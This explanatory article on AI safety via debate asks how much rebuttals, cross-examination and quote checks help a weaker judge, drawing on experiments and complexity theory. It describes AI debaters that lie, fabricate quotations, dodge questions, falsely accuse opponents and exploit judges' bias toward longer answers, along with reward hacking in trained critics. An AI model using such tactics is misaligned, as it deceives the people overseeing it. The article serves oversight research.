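# How much a right of reply helps a judge find the truth between AI advocates

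## What a right of reply is and how its worth is measured

Judged debate is a method of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two advocates, usually two copies of one language model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do picks one of the answers. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An advocate needs a turn to speak in order to refute a lie, so the designer of a debate has to decide how many of these turns to allow and what kind.

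This kind of supervision is needed because of how companies train their models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a rater who does not understand the science cannot usefully assess. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that such raters will train a model merely to sound truthful. A second copy of the model has the same knowledge as the first, and rewarding it for winning the debate gives it an incentive to expose the first copy's mistakes. The judge then has the easier job of recognising a flaw after it has been pointed out.

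To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They often use questions about a short science-fiction story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. They assign the correct answer to one debater, called the "honest debater", and an incorrect answer to the other, called the "dishonest debater", regardless of what either believes. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer.

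The usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One advocate argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues back. The experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a deliberately pessimistic model of training from human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. An everyday chatbot, however, chooses its own answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested that version in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and their judge models were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer.

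Debate has beaten consultancy in many experiments, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replies. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that the result only shows that a judge does better hearing both sides than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. A debate with two speeches and no replies already has that advantage. Measuring the worth of a reply requires comparing a debate that includes it with the same debate stopped one turn earlier.

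### Rebuttal, cross-examination and outside checks

A turn is one speech by one side, and a round is one turn from each side. A side's first speech is its opening. Designs differ in what they allow after the openings, and "right of reply" covers at least three arrangements that help and harm in different ways.

A rebuttal is a later speech that answers what the other side has said. The honest debater can use it to supply the sentence that the opponent left out of a quotation, or to name the line where a calculation goes wrong. An honest debater who fails to do this can lose the debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the honest debater had not adequately answered the opponent. But the dishonest debater gets a rebuttal too, and can use it to make a sound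 argument look doubtful. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic to win against a model that was solving mathematics problems. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easy to sway.

Cross-examination means questioning the other side and holding it to its answers. An honest debater can use it to pin down a vague opponent, for example by asking whether the captain read the letter before or after the quarrel, since either answer may contradict the text. But a dishonest debater can ask questions that take a sentence to pose and a page to answer, then treat an incomplete answer as an admission. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, and in the "interactive" debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge, rather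 than the opposing debater, can ask questions between rounds. This is less effective because a judge who has not read the story hardly knows what to ask about. In 74% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected from consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and asking questions often did not help. Theorists also use "cross-examination" for a stricter device, the point challenge, in which one side writes out a whole argument, the other names a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

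An outside check can establish whether a quotation is genuine without relying on either debater. In many of the story experiments, software compares each quotation with the source text and marks it as genuine if it matches word for word. The honest debater can then use a verified quote as evidence, and nobody has to spend a turn disputing a forged one. The dishonest debater can still quote selectively, because a genuine sentence cut off just before the "but" passes the check. The judge also has to heed the mark, and Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes after being told not to trust them. Because the check is separate from the debaters' turns, any gain from rebuttal in an experiment that uses it throughout is in addition to the gain from checking.

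### Counting what a turn changes

In an invented example, a judge reads the opening arguments on 100 questions and gets 60 verdicts right. Both sides then rebut, and the judge decides each question again. Ten of the 40 wrong verdicts become right and 4 of the 60 right ones become wrong, so accuracy rises to 66%. The net gain of a turn is the number of verdicts it corrects minus the number it makes wrong, as a share of all questions. The net gain of a whole round is calculated the same way, and here it is (10 − 4) / 100, or 6 percentage points.

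Experimenters often publish only the number of correct verdicts before and after the replies, here 60 and 66 out of 100. It also helps to know how many verdicts the replies corrected and how many they spoiled. One reason is that the two counts have different denominators: the replies corrected 10 of the 40 wrong verdicts, or a quarter, and spoiled 4 of the 60 right ones, or one in fifteen. At the same rates, a better judge who was right 90 times after the openings would have 2.5 verdicts corrected and 6 spoiled, a net loss of 3.5 points. The replies would help only a judge who started below about 79 right out of 100. These rates may not carry over, and a better judge is presumably harder to mislead, but a gain measured with a poor judge doesn't guarantee a gain with a good one.

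The number of corrections depends mostly on how well honest debaters use the reply, while the number of spoiled verdicts depends mostly on how well dishonest debaters use it. If both sides become more skilful, both numbers may grow, and we can't tell in advance which will grow faster.

Some mistakes may also matter more than others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a format in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic argues about whether it is right. They argue that if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. On that view, a round that undid ten unfair rejections but added four false acceptances could do more harm than good, despite its net gain of 6 points.

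The last reason is chance. Only 14 verdicts changed in the example, and 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. If the round had corrected 6 verdicts and spoiled none, the net gain would still have been 6 points, but 6 tosses would all land the same way only about 3% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired verdicts, uses this reasoning and ignores verdicts that didn't change. An experiment on 100 questions can therefore easily miss a gain of 6 points, and a finding that extra rounds made no significant difference may reflect this.

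In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, then choose again after a three-round debate or a consultancy. They counted switches from the wrong statement to the right one and from the right statement to the wrong one.

| | People | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
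|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 20.65% | 4.35% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 51.25% → 48.75% |

Consultancy and debate corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy misled five times as large a share. Average confidence, on a scale of 100, rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. But people in this experiment gave their first verdict before reading anything, so the figures measure the worth of an entire debate and can't show how much any single turn contributed.

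Elasky and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rebuttal. They had the same judge model decide once from the openings alone and once from the full debate. For the pairs of models where debate helped at all, the two verdicts agreed in 94 to 99% of cases, so hearing the full debate cannot have raised or lowered the judge's accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. However, their critic saw the proposer's answer before speaking, so even the openings contained a reply of sorts.

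Judge accuracy can also be a poor way to compare very different methods. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a model freely chooses to say. Since current models mostly tell the truth, this judge would be very accurate while providing no supervision. They prefer to measure how much better an advocate fares by arguing for the truth. If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The objection matters little here, because when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we score, so this measure amounts to judge accuracy.

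### What else an extra turn brings

Adding a round to a debate changes several things at once, and only one of them is that the sides can answer each other.

The most obvious confounder is length. AI judges tend to favour whoever writes more. In Khan and colleagues' tests, debaters with a higher word limit earned better ratings from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic in 2026 without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it was soon winning on almost every problem. Experimenters therefore cap the speeches. Khan and colleagues limited a three-round transcript to 900 words, with 150 for each debater's speech and 300 for a consultant's, so that a debate was as long as a consultancy. But under the same cap per speech, a three-round debate can still be three times as long as a one-round debate.

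Later rounds also give the judge more evidence. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn from stories averaging 27,700 characters, so each round could reveal up to 1.8% of the story, and six rounds nearly 11%. They point out that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole text, and the judge would not need the debate. A judge who improves in round three may have benefited from the reply, or only from seeing more of the story.

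The order of speaking also affects who can reply. In a simultaneous round, neither side sees the other's current speech, but in a sequential round the second speaker does, and may finish with a point that nobody can answer. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in 2024. Carro and colleagues nevertheless avoided sequential turns, citing earlier evidence that they bias the judge towards the second speaker, and presented every debate in both orders. An odd number of turns is also awkward, because when a solver rebuts a critic's attack on its answer, the rebuttal both adds a turn and moves the last word from the critic to the solver.

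How much a reply can help also depends on why the judge needs help. With an information gap, the debaters have seen a text that the judge has not, so a rebuttal can add a decisive new fact. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same problem but the debaters reason better about it, and a rebuttal can only direct the judge's attention to something already in view. Kenton and colleagues compared both kinds in 2024. When the text was hidden, judges did better with debate than alone, at least for all but the weakest judge model. Results elsewhere were mixed. A gain found with hidden texts may therefore come from retrieving facts, which would not carry over to checking a proof.

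Most experiments instruct a model to argue for a side but do not train it to win. Companies train their models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the incorrect answer would often concede. A debater that concedes rarely misleads the judge, so these experiments probably overstate the value of a reply. They could also understate it, since an honest debater without training in how to win may waste its third turn. Optimising the debaters to win removes both problems but creates a risk of judge exploitation, in which a debater wins more often by using the judge's systematic errors while being right less often. Elasky and colleagues add that a rebuttal that changes no verdict in a test might still be useful during training, which their own design could not detect.

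The question is how much the second, third or sixth turn adds to judge accuracy when words and evidence are held fixed. A clean experiment would have both sides write two versions of a second speech, one after reading the opponent's opening and one without reading it. Both versions would have the same length and the same allowance of quotations. The difference in judge accuracy between them would measure the value of the reply itself.

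## Complexity theory: what each added turn lets a judge decide

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts questions by how much time or memory it takes to answer them. By this standard, an added turn helps if it lets the judge decide a kind of question that was out of reach before. Irving and colleagues worked out which kinds of question each turn adds in an idealised debate. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, which must be quick but never makes a mistake, and gave the two debaters, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no.

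"Quick" here means in polynomial time. The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. An exponential like 2ⁿ grows much faster, doubling with every extra symbol. The class P consists of the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, so a judge who hears no advocates can decide exactly the questions in P.

### From no speeches to many

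Suppose someone asks whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another, an example from complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method. But if Alice names 300 people, the judge only has to look up 44,850 friendships. NP is the class of questions for which a yes answer has a proof like this, short enough to read and quick to check. In symbols, the judge can decide claims of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some speech x makes H accept.

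Bob's reply adds nothing here. If no such group exists, then no list of names will pass the check, whether or not Bob speaks.

Alice might instead claim that *no* 300 users are all friends. She can't prove this by naming users. But if she is wrong, Bob can name 300 who are, so if Bob is a perfect opponent and names nobody, the judge can conclude that she is right. A reply therefore lets the judge check claims that something does not exist.

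With a speech and a reply, the judge can also decide claims that combine the two kinds, in the form "there is an x that no objection y can defeat", or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). These make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂P. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. If the judge can compare any two places, Alice can win only by naming the best, and the judge never has to look through the whole list.

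In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice suggests Alaska for a vacation and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure would have picked Bali after the second speech, or Alaska after the third. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. They also don't let Alice switch to Hawaii in her second speech, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. This keeps the debate on a single line of argument.

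Each further speech adds another "there is" or "for all" to the claim. (Irving and colleagues call each speech a round; here a round is two speeches.)

| Speeches | Claims the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| a fixed number n | n alternating "there is" and "for all" | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | as many alternations as speeches | PSPACE |

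The result in the last row is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that two players with unlimited computing power, arguing before a polynomial-time referee, can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, according to Feigenbaum's 1998 survey, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

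### A formula played as a game

In the standard example of a PSPACE problem, two sides take turns filling in the variables of a logical formula. Alice chooses the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true, while Bob chooses the "for all" variables and tries to make it false.

Say Alice claims that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that satisfies all three of these conditions:

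1. x or z
2. not x, or y
3. y, or not z

Each variable is true or false, and "or" includes the case where both parts hold. The claim is false. But if nobody replies and Alice chooses all three values herself, she can set them all to true. The judge then finds that the conditions hold and accepts the claim, even though Alice needed to show that it works for every y and has shown it only for the one she chose.

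If Bob chooses y, he says "false", and Alice loses whatever she does:

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's z | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 2 and 3 |
| true | false | false | 2 |
| false | false | true | 3 |
| false | false | false | 1 |

Changing the first condition to "not y, or z" makes the claim true and shows why the third speech is needed. Alice sets x to false, waits for Bob to choose y, and gives z the same value. If the debate ended with Bob's speech, she would have to announce z before hearing y, and Bob would win by picking the opposite value. The judge would then reject a true claim. Bob's reply is also needed, because without it the judge would accept the original, false claim.

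A fourth speech would add nothing to either game, since there are no variables left. In this theory, extra turns help until the debate is as deep as the question, and then their value drops to zero instead of tapering off.

### How a short debate settles a long computation

A PSPACE question can take exponentially many steps to work out, but the debate about it is short. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many primes lie below a large number. For 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 40 such exchanges they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and test whether that last number is prime.

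The same halving works for a long simulation, where Alice gives the state at the midpoint and Bob says which half contains the error. In both cases the judge sees only one path through a large tree of possible disputes. The early exchanges aren't enough to decide the dispute. After 20 of the 40, the disputed range still holds about a million numbers, so a judge who can test only one number needs all 40.

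This protocol fails if the simulation involves chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest Alice could choose the random noise so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no faulty step to point to, however many turns he gets. The researchers left open how to debate such questions naturally.

### What the result assumes

The theorem requires optimal play. In the false formula above, if Alice opened with "true" and Bob chose y by tossing a coin, Bob would lose half the time. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal debaters would still be mostly honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument". The two sides also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may be able to tell lies the other can't refute.

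If both sides play optimally and Bob can refute every lie, Alice does best to tell the truth from the start, so Bob's reply never corrects a verdict. The reply's net gain, counted as in the previous section, would then be zero, even though Alice is honest only because Bob could reply. Researchers can see the reply's effect by assigning one side to lie, as most do.

The judge also has to be right about the last small step, because the whole verdict now rests on it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Somebody who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this follows. It is less clear that people can do this reliably,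 and Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each speech, because if it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

The theory also assumes that the advocates have unlimited computation. A real Bob may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. A later section discusses this problem.

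Nobody has proved that any class in the table is larger than the one above it. If P equalled NP, the judge could work out the effect of the last speech in a debate without hearing it, then do the same for the speech before that, and so on. No fixed number of turns would then let the judge decide anything new. Nobody has ruled out even P = PSPACE. Fortnow, who on 3 December 2026 described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics, is confident that the two classes differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

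Such confidence can be misplaced. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had built many other results, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions like the three above, with three variables in each. The new algorithm is faster than exponential time but still far slower than polynomial time, so the table is still correct.

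A proof that P and NP differ also wouldn't show that ordinary questions are hard. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work fine on the problems people care about. The table describes the hardest questions in each class, and a judge may need no help with most of the others.

### Four pixels or six

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Only the two debaters could see the image. Each argued for a digit, and they took turns revealing one inked pixel to the judge, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen inked pixels. The debaters planned their moves with a search program that had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations per move, so they came close to optimal play.

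In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before either side revealed a pixel. The honest side played one game against each of the nine possible lies and was credited with a win only if it won all nine. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
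| – honest side moves first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| – honest side moves last | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Debate, liar committed | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| – honest side moves first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| – honest side moves last | 86.7% | 90.4% |

The main result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, combines two changes. Letting opponents choose the pixels added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Making the liar commit added another 14.5 and 25.5 points, respectively.

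Commitment helps the honest debater because the liar can't change its claim, so the judge compares only two digits. With four pixels, each debater shows two. Two pixels may be enough to show that a 3 isn't a 7, but without commitment they have to rule out all nine wrong digits, because the liar can wait to see which ones still look possible.

Commitment also made additional turns less useful. Going from four pixels to six, which gives each side one more turn, raised the judge's accuracy by 14.7 points when the liar was free to adapt and by 3.7 when it was not. The advantage of moving last also shrank, from between 14 and 17 points to about 3. In this game, fixing the claim in advance helped more than an extra turn for each side: accuracy was 85.2% with four pixels and commitment, and 74.4% with six pixels and no commitment. Part of the gain from an extra turn may again come from the new evidence,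 since the judge alone gained 11.2 points from two more random pixels, though a separate judge was trained for each number of pixels.

Some lies survived even with commitment, mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The paper suggests this was because debaters could show only inked pixels. To prove that a 5 isn't an 8, the honest debater would want to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink. A right of reply is of limited use if the rules exclude the evidence a reply needs.

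Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal it, he effectively concedes that she is right. The option to reveal a pixel can therefore settle a claim even when nobody uses it. Irving and colleagues played this only informally, and found it extremely difficult to lie against people who knew how to play.

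### When the judge asks the questions

In all of these games the speeches are public and the judge only listens. Theorists have also studied judges who question the debaters, and some of their results cast doubt on how much the opponent and the number of turns matter.

In an interactive proof, a judge questions a single advocate and nobody argues back. With polynomially many questions, some of them random, this judge can decide exactly PSPACE, so in theory a consultancy with a perfect questioner is as powerful as an open debate. The proof depends on translating the claim into algebra, where a lie about one value forces lies at almost every other point and a random question is likely to hit one. Questions about a short story or a policy report can't be translated this way.

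Another line of work shows that the judge hardly needs to read the debate. Feigenbaum, who did this research with Condon, Lund and Shor, describes debates in which the players encode their speeches so that the judge can check a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is. The judge always accepts a true claim and rejects a false one at least two-thirds of the time. Since most of the moves go unread, the turns help because each side has to commit to statements while the other can respond, not because the judge has more to read. As with interactive proofs, though, nobody knows how to encode an ordinary argument like this.

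In a refereed game, the judge questions both sides and keeps each one's messages secret from the other, so neither can fit its story to what the other has just said. According to Gutoski's *Short Quantum Games* (2005), Feige and Kilian proved in *Making Games Short* (1997) that a single round of such a game is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE. In that round, the judge sends one message to each side, both answer, and the judge decides. One private exchange can therefore replace the polynomially many speeches of an open debate, at least if the judge knows what to ask and tolerates a small chance of error.

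With polynomially many private rounds, the judge can decide EXP, the class of questions that a program can answer in exponential time. The judge can't decide more than that, because a program can list all the ways such a game might go and solve it in exponential time, using an algorithm that Koller and Megiddo published in 1992. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P, so this is the first gain that doesn't depend on an unproved separation. They don't know how much of the gain comes from the first round and how much from later ones, because nobody has proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE.

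Complexity theorists know even less about a judge who gets a few more exchanges, which is the case closest to a real debate. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists as an open question how powerful private games are when they have a fixed number of rounds greater than one.

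## Cross-examination in theory: commitment and the single challenged step

In a refereed game the judge has to know what to ask. A judge who doesn't understand the subject often won't, but the opposing debater usually will. Theorists have designed two rules that use the debater's knowledge, and they call both cross-examination. One lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent to establish what the opponent meant. The other is the point challenge to a single step of a written argument.

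### People debating physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI had people play the part of AI debaters. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of this work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges found it confusing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

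In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Judges from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk tended to rush, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges. These judges could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but that didn't work reliably either.

The dishonest debater could often avoid the honest debater's questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then asked a new question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Both sides often repeated the most compelling part of their case, so the extra turns did little to settle the dispute.

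Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that closer reading wouldn't necessarily have solved this. Someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake doesn't know which alleged mistake to examine. The debaters do know, so the team had them narrow the dispute round by round. Each side supported its answer with two to four claims totalling at most 250 characters, and objected to the other side's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

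Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and in its tests the team gave this choice to the dishonest debater as a precaution. Barnes told Filan about a different rule, under which either debater may choose but loses a few points for doing so. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

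### An extra prime between 0 and 10

Narrowing the dispute caused a new problem, because a 250-character claim leaves a lot undefined. There are four primes between 0 and 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater can answer a challenge to the first count by listing 2, 3 and 5, or a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Both lists look fine, but both include 5, and a judge who concentrates on the last round sees only one list.

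Where the argument fails depends on what "between" means:

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Yes | The two ranges overlap, so adding 3 and 2 counts 5 twice |
| No | Only 7 lies in the range, so the claim of two primes is false |

The honest debater has to know what the claim means before deciding what to attack. Asking openly doesn't help much, because the dishonest debater can see where the question is leading and pick the safer meaning. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent that was saved when it wrote the claim and has seen nothing since. In their example debate, which starts with a false count of the primes up to 20, the copy answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the claim about that range and wins.

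With primes, the honest debater could point out the double counting. Explaining the error is harder in a debate about physics. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and the air together increased. The team found that honest debaters couldn't reliably explain such a difference within the character limit to a judge who was new to the concepts.

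### What a saved copy adds

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many, because each possible objection leads to others. Barnes told Filan that Chelsea Voss suggested putting the question instead to a copy of the debater saved earlier, which lacks the later knowledge. The saved copy works like a complete list of advance commitments, except that each item is written down only when someone asks about it.

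The team's rules limit questions and answers to 200 characters each. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If the copy has a settled meaning in mind, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. If the copy picks a meaning at random, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers. A copy that chose between two meanings with equal probability would have only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer all ten times. The copy might also refuse to answer, and then the team could only hope the judge would hold the refusal against it.

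Unlike an extra rebuttal, cross-examination happens out of the judge's sight, so ten questions give the judge no more to read than one. It can help the judge without adding new facts about the subject, because it stops the dishonest debater from using later turns to change what earlier ones meant.

The evidence that cross-examination works is thin. Barnes and colleagues write that it seemed to help in several practical examples, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had been doing. Because people can't be copied, the team rewound debates instead. If a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, the debater committed to it and both replayed the debate from the earlier point. Rewinding relies on both players acting in good faith, so it can't show what happens when a debater tries to abuse the rule.

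### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues state that, in theory, questioning copies of a debater raises the power of debate from PSPACE, the class of questions an open debate can settle, to NEXP. A yes answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

An open debate can't go that far because the judge has to read the states of the computation that the debaters are arguing about. When they halve the dispute, Alice has to describe the state at the midpoint, and she can do so only vaguely if that state is longer than the entire debate. After a couple of exchanges, her description may fit the first half under one interpretation and the second half under another, so Bob can't show that either half contains the error.

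With saved copies, Bob can ask for a single bit of a state, such as the 5,000th bit at the midpoint. Suppose that for every such question the copies give one answer more than half the time. Those majority answers define every state in full, even though nobody writes one out. Bob can use them to find the error and halve the dispute until it concerns one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice now gives a different value for one of those bits, Bob asks the early copies for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

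One commenter on the post found the proof hard to parse and asked for the theorem to be stated in standard terms. Another questioned the assumption that the honest debater knows what the copy will answer. Two copies of a model may know different things by the middle of a debate if each has been thinking about its own side. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained weights, which would make them one model consulted twice, but acknowledged that such details were uncertain.

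A longer exchange concerned a version for human teams, which Barnes and colleagues had proposed but not tested. One member of each team leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition, Bob's partner answers the same question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which came from Bob's partner. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should make this accusation. Another suggested a yes-or-no question instead, with Bob's team losing if its two members disagree. But then Alice can ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. A right to question the other side apparently needs a penalty for using it without cause.

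Saved copies don't help with some other objections. One commenter observed that many human disputes, such as whether viruses are alive, have no right answer because the question is vague. Questioning a copy can clarify what a debater meant by "alive", but it doesn't make the original question any less vague. Another commenter worried that training would produce debaters who are good at convincing people, rather than at convincing them of the truth.

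Barnes and colleagues also worry that the game may have no stable way to play. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. Since the opponent is a copy too, anything that helps the debater match its own copies also helps the opponent predict it. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. Training on such a game might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

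### The point challenge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of training a model to write legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read each draft in full would be far too expensive. The researchers wanted a debate in which the number of human judgements stays the same however long the document is. They also wanted honest debaters to need little more computing than it takes to do the job once, not the unlimited computing that earlier theory assumed.

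They treat the job as a computation of T steps. Some steps are mechanical, while others call for human judgement, such as whether a clause is clear. In the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If it is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

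If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob can find one by doing the computation himself and looking for the first step where her version differs from his. Her step there is a mistake, because the two versions agree on everything before it. If Alice's answer is true and she has made no mistakes, any step that Bob names will pass the check. More computing power doesn't help the liar in either case.

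The table compares the resources needed for cross-examination with those needed for halving the dispute. S is the length of a full snapshot of the computation, and l is the length of one question put to a human. The figures are correct up to a constant factor.

| | Halving | Point challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between the debaters | log T | 1 |
| Work for each honest debater | T log T | T log T |
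| Work for the judge | S log T | l log T |
| Human judgements | a fixed number | a fixed number |

For a computation of 1,048,576 steps, halving takes about 20 exchanges, and the judge has to look at a full snapshot in each. A point challenge takes one exchange, and the judge looks at only one step.

The honest debater has less to do than the whole job would require, but that may still be a lot, since the whole job may be too much to do. An honest debater may fail to find the flaw in a long argument, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different form of debate to address it.

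The point challenge is called "cross-examination" because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define that term broadly. Under their definition, everyone can question independent copies of the debaters, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. The simple version above uses only the second of these, and it doesn't need copies because Alice has already committed herself in writing.

### When the steps involve chance

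Copies become useful again if the computation involves chance, as it must if human raters don't always agree. Irving and colleagues left this case open in 2018 because a dishonest Alice could choose the random noise. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states a probability for each step, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies, so neither can depend on the other. The fractional part of their sum decides the outcome of the step. The outcome is fair as long as one of the numbers is truly random, so Alice can no longer choose the noise.

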